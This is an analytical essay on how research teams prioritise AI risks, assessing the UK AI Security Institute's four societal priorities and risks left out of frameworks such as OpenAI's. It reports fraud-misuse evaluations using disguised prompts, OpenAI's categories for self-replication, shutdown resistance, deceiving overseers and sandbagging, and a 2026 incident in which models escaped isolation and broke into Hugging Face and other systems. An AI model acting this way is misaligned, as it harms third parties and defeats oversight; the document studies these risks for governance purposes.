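Real studies are less informative. Suppose a study gives the right answer 80% of the time, whether or not the harm is real. If the initial probability of harm is 0.2, a positive result raises it to 0.5, and the government should buy the remedy. A negative result lowers it to about 0.06, and the government should do nothing. The expected cost with the study is 7.2, so the study is worth 2.8, about a third of the value of perfect information. If the initial probability is 0.9, even a negative result leaves it at about 0.69. The government should then buy the remedy whatever the study finds, so the study is worth nothing.

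The study is also worth less if harm occurs while it runs. If a tenth of the harm would happen in that time, the study's value at 0.2 falls from 2.8 to 1.2. If the harm will soon become irreversible, it may be better to buy the remedy without waiting for the results.

Experts seem to recognise the value of information when they score research. *Setting health research priorities using the CHNRI method* (Rudan, Yoshida and colleagues, 2017) reports that in the first 50 CHNRI exercises, experts gave top priority to descriptive research whenever a health problem was poorly understood. Such research includes measuring how common the problem is and what causes it. The paper also suggests that longer planning periods would have shifted priorities away from delivering existing treatments and towards discovering new ones. A team that plans only two years ahead may therefore rate basic research as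 intractable simply because it would take five.

Loss of control ranks above fraud only if its trackability times tractability is above about 0.013, so the team could start with a cheap project that gathers evidence on whether it is. A six-month pilot that tries to detect simulated losses of control won't settle the question, but if it fails completely, the team could reasonably move the money to fraud.

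### Checking whether the ranking holds

A sensitivity check tests whether the ranking changes when the assumptions do. The simplest version changes one rating at a time. With tenfold steps of severity, lowering the tractability of loss of control by one point halves its value to 4.8, but it stays first. Lowering its severity by one point instead cuts its value to 0.96 and puts it behind financial instability. Raising the severity of financial instability by one point increases that risk's value to 21.6 and puts it first. A disagreement over one point of severity therefore matters much more than a disagreement over one point of any other rating.

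The next thing to check is the assumption that each point of severity means ten times more harm. If each point means less than about 2.9 times more harm, fraud comes first, and if it means more, loss of control does. A team doesn't need to know the exact figure, only whether it is closer to two or to ten. On a scale like the one Saeri and colleagues used, it is clearly far above 2.9.

Changing one thing at a time can miss the effect of changing several together. Suppose the raters can't agree whether the severity of fraud is 3 or 4, or whether the severities of financial instability and loss of control are each 4 or 5. Of the eight possible combinations, financial instability comes first in five, loss of control in two and fraud in one. Financial instability ranked second under the original ratings, but if the eight combinations are equally likely, it is the most likely to deserve first place.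 If more ratings are in doubt, a computer can draw thousands of combinations at random and count how often each risk comes first.

Only one of the six pairs of risks can be compared without weighting the tests. Fraud is rated at least as high as emotional dependence on every test, so any rule that rewards higher ratings will rank it at least as high overall. The order within each of the other five pairs depends on how much weight severity gets relative to the other tests. This team would learn more from spending a month studying how bad a market crash caused by AI agents could get than from asking its raters to score all four risks again.

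## Checking the tests against the four risks the Institute chose

AISI gave no ratings when it announced its four priorities, so outsiders can't run a sensitivity check on its list. They can still apply the tests to each area, using evidence up to late 2026. Much of that evidence appeared after July 2025, so a poor result now doesn't mean the choice was unreasonable then.

### Emotional dependence

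People grew attached to chatbots before frontier AI, but today's models can keep up a long personal conversation, so this risk passes the enablement test easily. Severity is harder to judge, because most of the evidence covers how many people use AI companions rather than how the companions affect them.

For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI surveyed 2,028 people, a sample matched to the UK census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, emotional support or social interaction, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The 4% is only about 80 respondents, but among roughly 55 million UK adults it would be about two million people. Most of this use may be harmless. The figures presumably include people who ask a chatbot how to word an awkward message to a friend as well as people who have stopped talking to friends.

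AISI came closer to measuring dependence by studying what people write when a companion service stops working. It followed a Reddit forum with about 2.5 million members who use Character.AI, a companion app. The forum normally got about 33 posts an hour, but that rose more than thirtyfold during an outage on 10 June. Many users described anxiety, depression or restlessness, and some said they were sleeping badly or neglecting responsibilities.

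An outage hits all users at once, whatever their mood, so it probably caused the distress that followed. But a thousand posts an hour come from at most 0.04% of members, and people also post heavily on forums when their email goes down. Some users clearly miss a companion badly when it disappears. We still don't know how many do, or whether they would be better off without one.

Gallup asked more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries about AI, as 404 Media reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (2026). A third had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship.

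The link between AI friends and loneliness could arise even if AI friends had no effect on anyone's loneliness. Suppose 200 of 1,000 young people are lonely, and half of the lonely people and a quarter of the others use an AI friend. Then 100 of the 300 users are lonely (33%), compared with 100 of the 700 non-users (14%).

Researchers need random assignment to separate cause from association. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues from MIT and OpenAI had 981 people use ChatGPT daily for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. The voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Whichever version they used, people who spent more time with the chatbot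 were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable.

The finding about heavy users is also an association, because participants chose how long to talk. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it couldn't show whether using one for a month makes people lonelier. A trial that paid half of a group of regular users to stop for a month would come closer to answering that, though the harm may take years to develop. AISI wrote that it had run its own large randomised trials on human-AI interaction, but it reports only the survey and the forum posts in its section on emotional dependence.

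So estimating the severity of emotional dependence means multiplying a fairly well-known number of users by a guess at the share who come to serious harm. With two million daily users, a share of one in a hundred would mean 20,000 people, and one in ten thousand would mean 200. Both are above the 50 victims in SB 53, but they would justify very different budgets.

A team can track use by repeating the survey each year. To track harm, it would have to follow the same people over time, which costs more but needs no new method. Companies could reduce the risk by changing how their products behave, and AISI has done some relevant work. In April 2026 it published a paper on how a user's phrasing affects a model's sycophancy (its tendency to flatter and agree). In June it published a benchmark that measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask. Neither tests whether users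 become less dependent.

### Fraud and crime

Of the four risks, fraud has by far the best data on losses. Criminals stole £1.28 billion through payment fraud in the UK in 2025, 4% more than in 2024, according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), which the trade body compiles from its members' data. In the first half of 2026, losses rose 8% from a year earlier to £659.5 million, according to Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026). Authorised push payment fraud, in which criminals trick people into sending the money themselves, rose 22% and made up nearly half of that total. Biometric Update reported that fraud, defined more widely, cost the UK economy £14.4 billion in 2023–24.

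Those totals are serious by most standards, but AI's share of them is much smaller and much less certain. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), gave AI a section of its own in its report on 2025. PPC Land reported that 22,364 of about a million complaints referred to AI, or 2%. They accounted for 4% of the losses, and most of that money went to investment scams, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*:

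| Complaints to the FBI, 2025 | All losses | Losses linked to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
| Everything else | $12.3 billion | $261 million | 2% |
| Total | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4% |

The FBI said its AI figures could be too low. They could also overstate what AI caused. A complaint may mention AI only because the scammer was selling a fake AI trading system, and some victims would have lost money even if the scammer had not used AI.

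In Britain, City of London Police counted 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor, up from 193 the year before. Losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million. If AI accounted for 4% of UK payment fraud, as it does in the FBI's figures, the losses would be about £50 million, five times what British victims reported. The datasets differ too much for this to be a reliable estimate, but the gap suggests how poorly anyone can measure AI's part in fraud. The fivefold rise in reports could also come partly from victims learning to suspect AI.

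AI doesn't easily explain which kinds of fraud grew, either. Cloned voices ought to help most with invoice scams, impersonation scams and CEO fraud (in which a criminal poses as an employee's boss). Yet UK losses from all three fell to record lows in 2025, which UK Finance credits to banks' spending on prevention and to better-informed customers. Purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs. BioCatch, which helps banks fight fraud, recorded 62% more scam attempts in 2025 at nine UK financial institutions. That rise would fit the earlier calculation for the invoice scam, in which AI mostly made attempts cheaper, but BioCatch attributes it to social engineering in general and benefits if the threat looks large.

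AISI has directly tested how much models help with fraud. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) ran 20,088 evaluations on 14 language models. With advice from police and policy experts, they wrote scripts for romance scams, CEO fraud and identity theft. Each script had twelve prompts, two for each of six stages: planning, researching the target, faking an identity, engaging the victim, avoiding detection and scaling up. Some scripts stated the criminal purpose, while others disguised it, for example as research for a security presentation.

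Another model graded each answer from 1 to 6 on two scales. Actionability measured how ready the material was to use in a fraud, and information access measured how much the answer improved on an ordinary web search.

| Score | Actionability | Information access |
|---|---|---|
| 2 or below: a refusal or generic information | 88.5% | 67.5% |
| 4 or above, all models | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| 4 or above, models with safeguards removed | 22.5% | 10.7% |

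In *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime*, AISI found that models gave more help with disguised requests than with openly criminal ones, but still not much. Larger and newer models gave no more help than others, and neither reasoning nor web search made a clear difference. AISI concluded that safety training, not capability, determines the risk.

This is awkward for a criterion about frontier AI, because if an open model stripped of its safeguards helps a fraudster more than the best commercial model, frontier capability isn't what enables the crime. But a refusal scores 1 however capable the model is, so the tests can't settle this or show how much a leading model would help if someone bypassed its safeguards.

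Other features of the tests probably make the help look smaller than it is. The prompts were fixed in advance, whereas a real criminal would press for more after a vague answer. The grades measure the quality of each answer, not the saving from producing thousands of adequate ones. Most importantly, AISI tested only text, although its July 2025 plan, *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*, put realistic audio, video and images first among the abilities that worried it. In February 2026 AISI announced a partnership with the voice company ElevenLabs to explore the security of voice AI, so evidence on cloned voices may follow.

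People can almost certainly reduce fraud. UK banks stopped 70p of every £1 that criminals tried to take in unauthorised payments in 2025. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform in a trial, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. But banks and platforms do most of this work, and the government has its own plan, the Home Office's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* (2026), backed by more than £250 million. AISI makes a narrower contribution, which few banks would make for themselves. It tests models, plans to test consumer apps built on them, and has built software to search anonymised, publicly available records of AI use for signs of crime.

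### Financial instability

Software caused sudden market falls long before frontier AI, so this risk passes the enablement test only if frontier AI adds to the danger. On 6 May 2010, automated trading sped up a fall of about 9% in American share prices, which recovered most of the loss within an hour. In 2012, a faulty program cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour.

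The most plausible addition is correlation. Suppose ten trading firms each use a different model, and each model has an independent 10% chance of responding to a piece of bad news by selling everything. The chance that all ten sell is one in ten billion. If all ten firms use the same model and it reacts the same way at every firm, the chance is 10%. Real firms fall between these extremes, and they are closer to the second when more of them build on the same few models.

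The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that widespread use of similar models could lead firms to take similar positions and act together under stress. The committee also said that a trading model might learn that crises are profitable and act to make one more likely.

*Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a survey of firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority. Three-quarters of the firms already used AI, but only 2% of the uses involved fully autonomous decisions. About a third of the uses came from outside suppliers, which matters for correlation because many firms may share a supplier. These figures are two years old, and agents have improved a great deal since.

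AISI looked for more recent signs in MCP servers, which connect AI agents to outside tools and data. It picked out more than 1,000 finance servers from 27,899 listings and sorted them into five levels of autonomy. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new servers let agents take actions, such as moving cryptocurrency or placing trades, instead of only reading data. This share rose most sharply in the last month.

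AISI counted published tools, not agents' trades, and it didn't check that the tools worked as described. A hobbyist's connector for moving a few pounds of cryptocurrency counts the same as one a hedge fund uses. The trend is a reasonable early indicator of exposure, but none of this evidence shows that frontier AI has caused a crash or even a near miss.

The risk still passes AISI's severity test, which requires only that the harm "could" be serious. It does less well on the tracking test. In *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, found that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI and lacked comparable data and agreed definitions. Surveys of how many firms use AI can't easily show whether those firms' systems would all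 sell at the same time.

Exchanges can halt trading and supervisors can order a bank to test its models, but AISI can do neither. The risk therefore passes the mitigation test if the "we" in "we can feasibly mitigate" includes the Bank of England, but not if it means AISI alone.

### Critical overreliance

AISI defined this priority in terms of the people who run energy grids, supply chains and telecommunications networks. Two months earlier, AISI had written in its research agenda that it was "currently unclear" how critical sectors were deploying advanced AI. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 has a section headed "Critical infrastructure", but all the evidence in that section comes from the finance connectors. The same dataset therefore has to support two of the four priorities, and it doesn't cover energy grids or telecommunications networks.

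There is better evidence that people accept wrong answers from a machine. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
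| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the cases right when the suggestion was wrong. People who use AI may also get worse at working without it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The patients and the doctors' workload may have changed too, so AI isn't the only possible cause.

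Neither study involved frontier AI or a power grid. The tendency to defer is probably general, but a control room has alarms, procedures and colleagues that a radiologist reading fifty images in an experiment lacks. Oddly, the strongest evidence for one of AISI's priorities comes from healthcare, a sector AISI put on its monitoring list.

The severity of this risk is easy to establish, because a long power cut kills people. But there is no count of how many operators use general-purpose AI, which decisions they use it for, or how often they overrule it. Without those figures, nobody can say whether near-term systems do enable the harm or only might.

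AISI could fill part of the gap with a method it already has. In early 2026 it had 500 people do work tasks with or without AI. It could recruit grid operators for a similar study, plant mistakes in the AI's answers, and count how many the operators caught. It could then test remedies the same way, such as making operators write down their own answer before seeing the AI's.

### Where the tests explain the choice

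| Area | Enabled by near-term AI | Could be serious | Can be tracked | Can be reduced | Do the tests explain the choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | Yes | Probably, but nobody knows how many people it harms | Use, yes; harm, at a cost | Plausibly, though hardly tested | Mostly |
| Fraud and crime | In text, only a little; voice and video untested | Yes in total; AI's share is small where anyone has measured it | Losses, yes; AI's share, poorly | Yes, mainly by banks and platforms | Partly |
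| Financial instability | Plausibly, within a few years | Yes, with little harm so far | Adoption, yes; correlation, hardly | Yes, by regulators | Only if regulators' powers count |
| Critical overreliance | Unclear for infrastructure | Yes | Not yet | Plausibly | Poorly |

If AISI had required each risk to pass every test, critical overreliance would have struggled to qualify, since there was neither a record of AI use in infrastructure nor a way to track it. It is also the only one of the four risks that AISI called potentially "catastrophic", so its severity most likely made up for weak evidence on the other tests. That can be a sensible way to choose, as the arithmetic on loss of control showed, but the wording of the criteria doesn't suggest it. However, AISI wrote of harms that it "believed" it could track, so a credible plan to build an indicator might have been enough.

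Fraud would probably have made the list without the tests, because AISI already had a ministerial mandate and a team that was hiring. Say, the managing editor of UKAuthority, reported that the government created AISI's criminal misuse team when it renamed the Institute in February 2025, five months before the tests appeared, and named fraud among the crimes that concerned it. AISI filed its plan for work on crime under "Societal Resilience" on 3 July 2025, three weeks before it announced the four priorities under the same heading.

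AISI's later publications suggest different priorities from the four risks it chose. Of the post titles on its blog from August 2025 to October 2026, one mentions fraud and none mentions emotional dependence, overreliance or financial markets. Jobs, voters and persuasion all appear in titles, though they belong to areas AISI meant only to monitor. The blog is an imperfect record of its priorities, because AISI also funds outside researchers and briefs ministers in private.

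### Why jobs and information were only on the monitoring list

The tests don't obviously exclude false information or unemployment. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues put both among the most serious risks on at least one measure. Employment is also much easier to track than the behaviour of grid operators.

AISI's own trial with 500 people is evidence that the risk to jobs meets the enablement test. *AI and the future of work* describes the trial's four tasks, which were chosen because they represent activities common to many occupations. With a model from early 2025, participants scored 25% higher on average and earned 61% more points per minute. But AI made people faster, not better, at interpreting information for others, and it made no measurable difference to how they planned and prioritised work. The results, which AISI treats as preliminary, show that AI can make workers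 more productive. They can't be used to predict employment, because an employer might respond by cutting jobs or by taking on more work. Still, AISI can repeat the trial with each new model, which makes it a better indicator than anything available for critical overreliance.

AISI came closest to publishing a reason five months after the choice, when it said in the *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its position let it identify societal impacts "closely coupled with capability progress, as opposed to more diffuse economic or environmental effects". This fairly describes what a laboratory that tests models does well, but it isn't one of the three tests and doesn't cleanly separate the two lists. People can become emotionally dependent on an ordinary model if a company markets it well, while what a model can do at work depends directly on its capabilities.

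AISI had evidence that might have justified giving information a lower priority, though it never cited that evidence as a reason. It surveyed nearly 2,500 UK voters and found that 32% of chatbot users, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters, had used AI to look up election topics in the week before the 2024 general election. In its randomised trials, people who researched political issues with a chatbot ended up about as well informed as people who searched the web. Both groups came to believe more true claims and fewer false ones.

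Other results from the same programme are more worrying. Larger models changed people's political attitudes more, and training a model to persuade had a bigger effect than making it larger. Small open models trained this way could be as persuasive as much larger ones. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Voters may therefore be fairly safe asking a neutral chatbot a question, but may not be if a campaign has trained the chatbot to persuade them. AISI acknowledges that other studies have found larger effects on belief in misinformation.

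Politics may also have mattered. UKTN (2025) reported that the February 2025 name change removed bias, copyright and freedom of speech from the Institute's focus, and that the fact-checker Full Fact objected. A government body that studies which claims voters believe can easily look as if it is policing what they believe. AISI has not given this as a reason, so this is a guess.

The published reasons therefore aren't enough. One sentence for each risk would have been sufficient, such as "AI's effects on jobs are serious and can be tracked, but another part of government is better placed to act on them." Readers could then have checked the claim, and AISI would have known when to revisit it.

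### What changed in 2026

In January 2026 the UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) concluded that the evidence did not yet answer many of the questions that mattered most for policy. The government gave this gap as a reason to set up a new AI and Future of Work Unit, although a strict trackability test would have counted it against researching the topic. AISI housed the unit's research arm and published its workplace trial as an early result in February. Within seven months AISI had gone from listing an interest in monitoring the labour market to running experiments on it.

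In June the UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) announced a separate body, modelled on AISI and run jointly by the Treasury and the technology department, to study AI's effects on productivity, jobs and growth. The Future of Work Unit moved again, joining the new body with its existing programme and LinkedIn data on skills and hiring. More than 20 large companies, including BT and EDF, agreed to share data on how they use AI at work, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to collaborate.

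The new institute also says it will concentrate on work where it has a "comparative advantage" and avoid duplicating what universities or companies could do equally well, a criterion missing from AISI's three tests. By that standard, AISI now has a good reason, which it lacked in July 2025, to leave most labour research to others. AISI's blog showed no new statement of societal priorities by late November 2026, sixteen months after the first.

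## Risks the criteria left out, and how to review a list

A risk that a team was right to leave off its list can come to belong on it within sixteen months. The team will probably notice when a risk on the list grows, because somebody is working on it, but it may have nobody watching the risks it rejected. OpenAI and the UK government have both publicly excluded risks, and enough time has passed to see what happened to those risks.

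### Persuasion

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework (December 2023) tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as biological weapons. A model would reach the Critical level for persuasion if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the tracked categories in April 2025. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people.

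OpenAI gave two main reasons. It believed many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and it said persuasion didn't meet the framework's criteria, which cover only severe harm. It would rely instead on rules against using its products for political campaigning, investigations of misuse, and work with others to label where digital content comes from.

OpenAI didn't say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Severity seems most likely, since the explanation refers to the definition of severe harm. But persuasion could also have failed the requirement that harm be immediate or impossible to remedy, because voters who are misled in one election can vote differently in the next. Anyone who wants to reopen the decision needs to know which criterion it failed, because evidence of greater harm would answer an objection about severity but not an objection that nobody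 can measure the capability.

One safety researcher outside OpenAI, who spoke to Goldman and Kahn anonymously, thought the decision was reasonable. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and more ambiguous than helping with a chemical attack. He had a point about the ambiguity, because persuasion can also do good. Researchers at Cornell and MIT found that conversations with chatbots got people to question conspiracy theories.

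Critics objected to the change for different reasons. Oren Etzioni, who had earlier dismissed Bostrom's worries about superhuman AI, called it a mistake because language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, an AI ethics researcher, argued that it ignored context, since persuasion may be far more dangerous to children or to people in authoritarian states. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about companies lowering the priority of a risk just as their models came closer to posing it.

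In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had left persuasion out because it saw the problem as mundane and reversible, and that he didn't expect the problem to stay that way. The 2023 threshold had been about what a future model might do, so judging that persuasion does limited damage today doesn't show that such a model would be harmless.

OpenAI could have moved persuasion to its Research Categories, the second tier to which it moved nuclear and radiological risks. Instead, it left persuasion out of both tiers. OpenAI said it would keep studying it, but the framework didn't require anyone to reconsider the exclusion.

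Others moved in the opposite direction. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, covering models that someone could misuse to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. That spring, some members of the European Parliament had complained that a draft of the Code of Practice made testing for disinformation voluntary. The final Code, by Samwald and colleagues, made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that developers must always assess.

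So OpenAI took up harmful manipulation again because of the law. Its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 lists this risk, which includes influence operations and election interference, beside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. OpenAI estimates severity and probability for the other three risks and defines three tiers of capability for each, but it defines no tiers for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory due to its nascency as a systemic risk area", and still thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it.

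"Nascency" is an odd word for a risk that OpenAI had tracked for sixteen months before dropping it. If the company had kept running its old tests once or twice a year, it would have had a series of results to start from. It can still test any old models it has kept, but it can no longer measure how people in 2025, with a year's less experience of chatbots, would have responded to them.

None of this proves that OpenAI misjudged the severity, since nobody has shown that a frontier model's persuasion has done harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. The exclusion is defensible as a rule about which models to hold back, but it is harder to defend as a reason to stop measuring persuasion, because continuing would have required very few resources.

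### Autonomy

OpenAI also broke up a category it had called Model Autonomy. It began tracking AI self-improvement, because an acceleration in AI research could be hard to follow and impossible to undo. The other parts became Research Categories because OpenAI considered their threat models "not yet sufficiently mature". With three additions, the second tier looked like this:

| Research Category | What the model could do | OpenAI's planned response |
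|---|---|---|
| Long-range autonomy | Carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
| Autonomous replication and adaptation | Survive, copy itself, resist shutdown and acquire resources | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining safeguards | Deceive its overseers or sabotage the controls on it | Require safeguards that still work against such a model |
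| Sandbagging | Behave differently in tests than in real use | Find a way to test around it, or assume a high level of ability |
| Nuclear and radiological | Help someone build a weapon undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

OpenAI came close to describing what would go wrong. In its entry on cybersecurity, it warned about models with long-range autonomy that could get past sandboxing (running a model in an isolated computing environment) or monitoring. It wrote that such models could compromise its ability to track and mitigate every other risk.

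In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks and had reduced their safeguards to see their full ability. The models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and into Hugging Face, which nobody had instructed them to target. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) adds that they hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

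OpenAI had a monitoring system, but it wasn't running on the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and the largest training runs, which it considered the riskiest work.

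That month OpenAI also described a separate problem in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). Staff were trying out a model trained for long-running tasks when it failed in ways the company's existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored limited access. Another company, Anthropic, said in July that three of its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

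There is a fair case that the criteria didn't fail. OpenAI had named the danger fifteen months earlier, and the break-in was a cyberattack, a risk it already tracked. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported that some experts thought the incident might mean OpenAI had already passed its own Critical threshold. Under its framework, OpenAI must halt development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. If those experts were right, OpenAI rated a tracked capability too low, and rearranging its list of categories wouldn't have helped.

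The second tier was still inadequate, because a finding of long-range autonomy triggered nothing by itself. The safeguards report was due only if the model also scored High or Critical in a Tracked Category. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, explained that few of those scores led to safeguards against misalignment inside the company. A High score in cybersecurity did, but only for "large-scale internal deployment", which may not include laboratory evaluations. A High score in self-improvement led only to security controls.

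The planned response to autonomous replication has a different weakness, which is that it would start late. OpenAI would begin tracking the capability once a model had it, and by OpenAI's definition such a model can already survive, spread and break the law well enough to cause severe harm.

OpenAI also set no dates for reviewing the Research Categories, promising only to do so "periodically". More than a year later, its governance framework still described its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, apart from those for self-improvement. The criteria seem to have put autonomy in a reasonable place in April 2025, but there was no deadline for moving it and no named person whose job was to argue for the move.

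Reports conflict about who was responsible that summer. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relayed a Financial Times report that at the end of July OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks and divided its work among other teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety. Those are the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI did not mention anyone in charge of autonomy, though it may well have had someone.

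On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework and involve outside organisations. It said it needed an approach that went beyond the current document, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In April 2025, the company had written that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached a Critical level. But it was still using the April 2025 version when it rated Astra Critical on 1 September.

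Later publications filled some of the gap. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, and said a framework to codify these practices was in progress. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described how the company contains models during research and monitors them when staff use them. OpenAI had not published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December 2026, so nobody outside the company can yet say whether autonomy will move up to the first tier.

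### Bias and freedom of speech

When the UK government launched the AI Safety Institute in 2023, it said the new body would explore risks ranging from social harms such as bias and misinformation to a loss of control over AI. In February 2025, the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the trade association techUK, describes the change as a stronger focus on security risks, including risks to national security.

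AISI published its three tests five months later, so they can't have been the reason, but they can still help check whether the reason could have been technical. Bias scores well on them. Employers can already use language models to sort job applications, so current systems enable the harm. Bias is also easier to track than almost anything on AISI's July list, because a researcher can submit the same application under two names and compare the answers. If the answers differ, the developer can retrain the model and the employer can stop using it.

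The severity of bias is harder to judge. One unfair rejection is a small harm compared with a power cut, but a model that sorts applications for thousands of employers may repeat it millions of times, and in medicine a biased formula can lead to deaths. Raman and colleagues thought large-scale discrimination serious enough to add to their list of intolerable risks. Bias would probably pass a test that requires only that a harm "could" be serious.

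A government could leave bias out for several other reasons:

- It causes less harm than cyberattacks or biological weapons. This is a judgement about severity, and better measurements could overturn it.
- Regulators for equality and data protection already deal with discrimination. This is a judgement about neglectedness, and it depends on whether those regulators can test AI models.
- A security body shouldn't take sides in arguments about fairness. This is a political judgement, and no measurement would settle it.

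Freedom of speech is a more clearly political case. Some people fear that AI will spread harmful speech, while others fear that companies and governments will use AI to suppress lawful speech. If a chatbot starts refusing more questions about immigration, the first group may think things have improved and the second may think they have got worse. Researchers could count the refusals accurately, but they couldn't choose an indicator that everyone would agree is bad when it rises.

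A government can have good political reasons to exclude a topic. Ministers answer to voters for what a government body does, and voters may not want it to study their speech. But excluding both bias and speech in a single sentence made two different decisions look like one, and left people to guess whether the government thought bias was harmless, someone else's job, or too contentious.

The boundary is also blurred in practice. According to techUK, the Institute was still investigating in May 2025 how AI might influence or manipulate people's opinions. This research overlaps with speech, but researchers can partly separate the two by measuring how much a chatbot changes people's beliefs and whether its claims are accurate, without deciding what anyone should be allowed to publish. The Institute's later trials with voters took this approach.

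The effects of excluding bias are much harder to see than those of the other two exclusions. Biased decisions don't produce an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, and an institute that isn't looking for bias won't notice if it gets worse.

A team unsure whether one of its exclusions is political can ask what finding would reverse it. If nobody can name one, the reason is political, and the team should record who made the decision. Such a decision is worth reconsidering after an election or a change of minister, but not because a new AI model has been released.

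### Recording why each risk was rejected

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* studied twelve companies' frameworks and found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. It points out that without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily distinguish sensible adaptation from a lowering of standards. OpenAI published such a log in April 2025. Its reasons for dropping persuasion were thin, but they gave critics something specific to dispute, whereas AISI gave readers nothing as specific about jobs.

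A research team can keep a register of rejected risks, with one line for each. Here are some invented entries:

| Risk | Why the team rejected it | Kind of judgement | Evidence that would readmit it | Next review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots that change votes | Measured effects are small and fade | Severity | A trial in which 3% of participants still intend to vote differently a month later | Six months, or when a party launches a chatbot |
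| Models that copy themselves | Models fail at several of the steps | Enablement | A model completes half of the steps in a test | Three months, or at the next major release |
| Biased hiring | A regulator already investigates it | Neglectedness | The regulator says that it can't test language models | One year, or at the regulator's next annual report |
| Limits on lawful speech | Ministers consider it outside the team's role | Political | A new decision by ministers | After a general election |

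Readmitting a risk should require less evidence than proving that the harm has arrived. The entry on self-copying therefore requires half of the steps. Requiring all of them would repeat the weakness in OpenAI's plan for autonomous replication.

The team should also write its threat models before it settles the list. Under OpenAI's framework, a risk needs a plausible threat model to become a Tracked Category, but much of the analysis comes later, in the detailed threat model for each category. If the team writes threat models only for the risks it has chosen, it can't use them to explain why it rejected others. Half a page would often be enough for a rejected risk, as long as it identifies the step at which the team thinks the path to harm would fail.

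### Setting review dates and triggers

How soon a team should review a rejected risk depends on how quickly the reason for rejecting it could stop being true. Suppose a team rejects a type of cyberattack because it would take a human expert six hours, and models can only manage tasks that take an expert two. If the length of task that models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it will reach six hours in about seven and a half months. A team that reviews its list once a year would notice more than four months late.

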